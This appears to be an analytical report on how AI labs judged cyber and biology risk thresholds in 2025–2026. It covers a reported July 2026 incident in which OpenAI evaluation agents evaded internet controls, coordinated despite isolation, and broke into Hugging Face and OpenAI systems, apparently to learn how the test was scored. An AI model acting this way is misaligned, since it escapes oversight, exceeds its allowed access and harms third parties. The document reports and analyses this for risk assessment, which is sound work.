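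In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models first got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The models had reduced safeguards for the test, and no human directed the attack.

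METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many were working on tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. OpenAI's figures support this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed. The UK institute's range incidents that month partly had the same cause.

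METR's numbers are estimates. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from omissions it pointed out. But OpenAI's own account confirms that the intrusion happened.

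The incident is stronger evidence of ability than a result on a practice network. Nobody had planted a weakness in Hugging Face's systems for the agents to find, and they exploited previously unknown flaws. Together they also reached milestones that METR thought they could not have reached separately, an ability that a test scoring one agent at a time would not measure.

The Hugging Face intrusion is poor evidence about criminal use. No one had chosen the company as a victim or tried to profit from the attack. The model behind most of the attack was unreleased, and the agents had far more computing power than an ordinary criminal could afford. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, which would make access less of an obstacle. The incident also can't show what the models of 2025 could do, because it involved newer models and came seven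 months after OpenAI's last cyber forecast of that year.

The incident is also evidence about defenders, whom most practice networks leave out. METR dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the activity on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running a cyber test, did not connect the activity to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a day after an alert about its internal systems.

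### The public record in biology

In biology, the public record contains attempts and suspicious research, but no completed attack involving a model. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times, September 2026) noted that earlier examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings, not the real world.

One of the few exceptions is a plot that Indian police broke up in November 2025. They arrested a doctor and two other men with alleged links to Islamic State, and accused the doctor of trying to make a toxin at home. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment by Indago Technologies, which found that he had used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to research materials and suppliers. An investigator told ThePrint that he had not finished making the toxin, and police did not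 yet know how the men meant to use it (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*). In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged all three over a conspiracy to carry out mass poisoning (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026).

The evidence for the chatbot's role is thin. It comes from one company's assessment, and ThePrint's account of the police investigation doesn't mention a chatbot. Even if the doctor did consult one, it may not have told him anything a search engine wouldn't have. Alexe also reports more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally made crude, impure preparations. Most of these cases came before chatbots, so another unfinished attempt isn't evidence that models have changed the risk.

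Police do disclose chatbot use when they find it. The AI Incident Database, citing NBC News, records two bombing cases in the United States in 2025 in which law enforcement pointed to the use of AI. Neither case involved biology, but they suggest that police would probably also have disclosed a chatbot's role in a biological attack if they had caught the attacker.

#### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believed no private company had made such a disclosure before. Two cases concerned work that could make viruses more dangerous, one how viruses evade the immune system, and two toxins that might also have medical uses. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

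Claude's help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

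Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic published. In the first case, the work was to take place at a military research institute, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof of a weapons programme. Several users hid their identity or location, but they had an innocent reason to, since Anthropic does not offer Claude where they work. One researcher's request that Claude keep descriptions of the work vague in official progress reports is harder to explain innocently.

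Anthropic was more cautious than Weber, and called the cases evidence of state-linked research with both peaceful and harmful uses, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude." The cases also have little bearing on the 2025 claims, which were about people of modest skill. At most, the cases support the worry about models helping experts.

Experts are more alarmed than the record of real-world incidents would suggest. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The 70% includes both experts who think the risk has already risen and experts who only expect it to, and neither belief is evidence of an attack.

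### Why a missing record means different things

A year and a half without a serious biological attack is weak evidence that AI models have made no difference, because such attacks are rare. Suppose that without AI one would happen every 20 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the year and a half after Claude Opus 4's release would then be about 93%. If models had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 86%, and if they had increased it tenfold, it would be 47%. The real rate is unknown, but the same reasoning applies to any event this rare.

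The same reasoning gives a much clearer answer in cyber. If investigators would normally find 100 extortion campaigns of a certain kind in a year, a doubling to 200 would be obvious within months. Extortionists have to contact their victims, and intruders leave traces on the machines they enter. If no one had found a case of AI-assisted hacking by late 2026, that would have been a good reason to doubt the warnings. The cases companies have found are best treated as a minimum, because a victim can often tell that someone broke in but not whether a model helped.

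Biological work is also slower and easier to hide. A project that began in 2025 might still be unfinished, and a state programme might never become public. Even a deliberate release could go unnoticed. Anthropic points out that the release of one virus that already circulates naturally would be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak.

Waiting for better evidence is also riskier in biology than in cyber. An extortion campaign against 17 organisations harms its victims, but it also lets companies improve their safeguards before a worse attack. In biology, the first clear case could be a pandemic. That is a good reason to take precautions before any attack has been recorded, though it is not evidence that one is near.

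## How the labs went from results to conclusions

When test results are unclear, a company's verdict depends on what it assumes by default. In their 2025 biology decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution because they could not show that a model was below the threshold. In cyber, OpenAI concluded that a model was below the threshold if it fell short on the tests, and took the precautionary approach only when a model had passed every test.

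| Decision | Main evidence | Stated rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology (May 2025) | Uplift close to Anthropic's limit, more concern from red-teamers, mixed results on question tests | If Anthropic cannot rule out the threshold, it applies the safeguards | Not ruled out; ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | A small improvement on models already "on the cusp" | Small gains can add up to a crossing | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
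| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cyber (November 2025) | Large gains on OpenAI's tests, but too many mistakes; no gain on Irregular's | Excelling on all three of OpenAI's tests is "necessary but not sufficient" | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber (February 2026) | Passes on all three tests; no success on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | If a model passes all three, OpenAI cannot rule out High | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |

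Company staff make these decisions. At Anthropic, one team tests the model and writes a report, a second team criticises the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. Anthropic keeps some of its biology thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, and OpenAI's system cards give no pass marks for the three cyber tests. Outsiders can therefore follow the labs' reasoning but can't apply the rules themselves.

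### Precaution in biology

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training and gave the decision-makers the scores for all of them, not only the released one. Some versions did better in biology and others in cyber, so a worrying score could count even if the released model did not repeat it, which is a reasonable bias for a company trying to rule out danger.

Opus 4 scored below several of Anthropic's published biology thresholds, including those for the weapons knowledge questions and LAB-Bench. Anthropic still could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, because the results of the planning trial and the red-teamers' findings suggested that the model might need them.

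OpenAI had less evidence for ChatGPT agent. The model did no better than earlier ones on the virology questions, and SecureBio found it roughly level with o3 except on tasks that benefit from searching many sources. OpenAI argued that each recent improvement might look minor on its own but that together they could push a model past the threshold. Anthropic had raised the same worry in May about its "creative biology" questions, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual change hides the fact that a threshold has been crossed.

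This is a good argument against waiting for a big jump. A company that reacts only to ten-point jumps would never react to a 20-point gain spread evenly over five models. But the argument doesn't show which model crossed the threshold. If o3 was on the cusp in April and ChatGPT agent was only slightly better in July, o3 may have needed the safeguards too.

Critics pointed out at the time that o3 had outscored 94% of virologists in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why this didn't amount to meaningful help for a novice. They also said OpenAI had not made clear what result would have worried it. Both criticisms are fair. OpenAI's decision was cautious, but none of the published July results explains why it began taking this precaution with ChatGPT agent and not with o3.

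More importantly, the same critics noticed that OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT agent depended on the safeguards working, whereas before July the company could defend a release by saying that the model lacked dangerous abilities. To judge whether the product was safe, readers now had to look at the attacks that outside testers had found, as well as the model's biology scores.

OpenAI continued to treat later models as High without repeating the argument. In February 2026, it wrote that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series. That model still scored below the median scientist on the written version of ProtocolQA.

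### A higher bar in cyber

OpenAI based its cyber rule on past attacks that had caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. OpenAI then linked its three tests (the professional CTFs, the cyber range and CVE-Bench) to those skills. Because the tests leave out so much of a real operation, it decided that even excelling on all three would not be enough for a High rating.

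OpenAI considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's scores on at least two evaluations, the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges (76%) and CVE-Bench (80%), strong but below the level for "potentially High" capability. It put particular weight on consistency, arguing that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale attacks.

The argument that inconsistency limits a model's cyber risk is doubtful, because consistency matters much less for a model with a competent operator than for one that attacks alone. In the case Anthropic reported in November 2025, spies used a model that sometimes invented login details, but they still got into several organisations because people checked its work.

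Irregular's tests supported the verdict better. The company found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and saw no sign that the model could automate a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target. But Irregular had not fully used compaction, and critics asked why OpenAI had not waited a few more days for a proper test.

A rule that requires a pass on every test can also miss a dangerous model. If a model really is High and has an independent 90% chance of passing each of three tests, it will fail at least one of them 27% of the time.

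Critics had a more basic objection to the words "necessary but not sufficient". They argued that if a model excels on every test, the company should either treat it as at least High or, if it thinks that would be a mistake, use harder tests. They thought the November scores were already high enough that the company had to do one or the other.

The objection is right about the rule as written. The three tests could rule out High capability or leave the question open, but no result could have shown that a model had it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to have shared some of this concern. It agreed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not have High capability, but recommended harder tests and suggested that OpenAI consider kinds of cyber harm beyond the two in its policy.

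#### What changed in February

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI called the pass marks "canary thresholds", meaning that reaching them is a sign of possible High capability. It repeated that excelling on the tests was not sufficient to prove High capability, but treated the model as High because it could no longer rule that out.

These two positions are compatible because one is about whether a model is High and the other about what to do while that is unknown. In practice, a model that failed any of the three tests was not High, and one that passed all three got the High safeguards. The critics' objection therefore mattered less than it had seemed in November.

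OpenAI now had a precautionary rule for cyber as well as biology, but a model had to do much more to trigger the cyber rule. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA and below the expert consensus on the tacit knowledge set. It would not have counted as High if OpenAI had required it to beat those scores, as it required cyber models to pass every test. If OpenAI had applied its biology reasoning to cyber, it would probably have treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in November, since that model had improved much more than ChatGPT agent had and OpenAI already expected the model's successors to reach the High threshold.

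The February verdict may also have depended on a very small difference. OpenAI explained that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had lacked the consistency required for High. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only three percentage points higher, a gap that could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on the CTFs. Only the cyber range showed a clear difference, with GPT-5.3-Codex passing 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passing eight. The verdict has a reasonable basis if OpenAI relied on the range results. If it relied on CVE-Bench instead, the pass mark was somewhere in the three-point gap, and chance may be the reason one model passed and the other didn't.

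*Model Evaluation*, by the outside tester Irregular, described GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, neither of which OpenAI had rated High, and called the new model's High rating a "conservative deployment posture". This doesn't show that OpenAI was too cautious in February, because if the models were that similar, it may instead have been not cautious enough in December, when it didn't rate the earlier two High.

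### Whether biology deserves a lower bar

A company can reasonably demand less proof that a model is dangerous when leaving out safeguards could do more harm. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards are worth having when p × H is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/H. A company should therefore add them once the chance of danger passes 5% if the harm prevented is 20 times the cost, or 0.1% if it is 1,000 times the cost.

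The main reason to put biology in the second group is that a pandemic could kill far more people than any recorded cyberattack has. A pandemic is also much harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a virus the way a company can restore its computers from a backup.

Safeguards also take a long time to build. By July 2025, OpenAI had spent more than a year on its biology safeguards. A company that waited for proof before starting would have to withhold the model for months or leave it in public use without safeguards. The same argument applies to cyber, where OpenAI said its February safeguards took months to build.

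Biology safeguards may also prevent more of the harm. OpenAI concluded from its analysis of possible attacks that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months, which gives the company many chances to notice and ban them. In a test on difficult examples, OpenAI's main biology monitor caught about 84% of the content it was meant to catch. Someone who kept asking dangerous questions would very probably trigger the monitor unless they had found a reliable way around it.

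In cyber, heavy restrictions can make people less safe. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers and often use the same methods, so a model that refuses to help one group will often refuse the other. OpenAI therefore let logged-in users keep GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring, and required identity checks only from those who often used them for high-risk work. It set much tighter limits in biology under the same "High" label. It had trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed practical help on biology that could serve both good and bad purposes.

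#### The case against

The calculation is weak because nobody knows p or H. A large enough H would justify safeguards on almost no evidence, including for models well before ChatGPT agent. Later laboratory evidence suggests that p was low for novices in 2025. Active Site's trial found no sign that mid-2025 models helped novices complete the core laboratory work, though it could not exclude a moderate effect. H is also smaller if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model.

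Legitimate researchers bear much of the burden of these restrictions. About 35% of the flags that OpenAI's biology monitor raised on the difficult test set were wrong. That figure does not apply to ordinary use, where dangerous content is rarer but most conversations are easier to judge. Even a correct flag can stop useful work, because the category that OpenAI calls "high risk dual use biology" can include research on vaccines and drugs. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version, but it was still building that programme when the restrictions took effect.

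Comparing a pandemic with a single hack also exaggerates the difference in severity between biological and cyber harm. Anthropic estimated the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If models increased that by a tenth, the extra damage would be $10 billion to $100 billion a year, even if no single attack were catastrophic. OpenAI's cyber rule concerned attacks that cause severe harm and was not designed to catch cumulative damage from smaller ones. OpenAI explicitly set aside ordinary phishing and opportunistic ransomware as a different problem.

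On balance, a lower bar for biology was justified in 2025 because the possible harm was much harder to undo and the restrictions affected a fairly narrow range of work. But "we cannot rule it out" is a weak reason to keep restrictions indefinitely, because a company can always fail to rule something out by testing too little. Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 provisional, and a year later it was applying the same level of protection to its leading models by default. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a result that would lead it to lift the biology safeguards.

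### How the forecasts turned out

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI predicted that upcoming models would reach High in biology, and 29 days later it treated ChatGPT agent as High. In November it predicted that models would cross the cyber threshold "in the near future", and about 11 weeks later it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

The match between OpenAI's forecasts and its later ratings is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI also set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and issued the ratings. In both cases it said it had no definitive evidence that the models had crossed the threshold. The ratings show that OpenAI acted as it expected to, which is weaker than showing that the models had the capabilities it predicted. "Near future" is also vague enough to fit a wait of three months or two years.

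#### Astra

Better evidence for the cyber forecast came from GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, about four weeks before the model's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments.

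A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the uncertain verdict with a finding that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during a test that OpenAI had built from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

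This is a much higher standard of proof than in any of the four earlier decisions. The browser and the operating system were real products that their makers had tried to protect, so there is no need to guess how success on an artificial exercise would carry over to them. The verdict still involves some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described attacks on only a few. The UK AI Security Institute later provided outside support for the finding, as Astra solved its hardened practice network in every completed run.

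OpenAI's forecast of November 2025 therefore held up and was, if anything, too modest, because less than ten months later OpenAI had a model beyond the level it had predicted. The date when models first crossed the High threshold is less certain. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as High, yet GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the UK institute's hardened network. It may have qualified through its ability to find and exploit flaws, the other route to High, but models could have first crossed the threshold well after February.

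The Critical rating affected OpenAI as well as its customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's policy requires safeguards at this level even for internal use. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security, so precaution in cyber by then had drawbacks much like those in biology.

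#### Biology ratings in late 2026

OpenAI's biology rating did not change in the same period. Notebookcheck reported that Astra was rated High for biological and chemical risk, the level OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT agent 14 months earlier. Notebookcheck took this to mean that Astra could not yet create a new virus or chemical threat entirely on its own. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, however, a model could also reach the level above High by enabling an expert to create a new threat.

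Anthropic similarly kept its novice-level protections on its leading models and judged that neither Claude Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reached the higher threshold. Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3 Pro below its biology alert threshold in November 2025 but has since changed its framework, so its later ratings will not be directly comparable.

Models can become more capable in biology without a change in their rating. OpenAI's High level in biology covers everything from a model that might help a novice to one that falls just short of helping an expert invent a new threat. Models' scores on biology tests rose considerably between ChatGPT agent and Astra, but the rating stayed at High.
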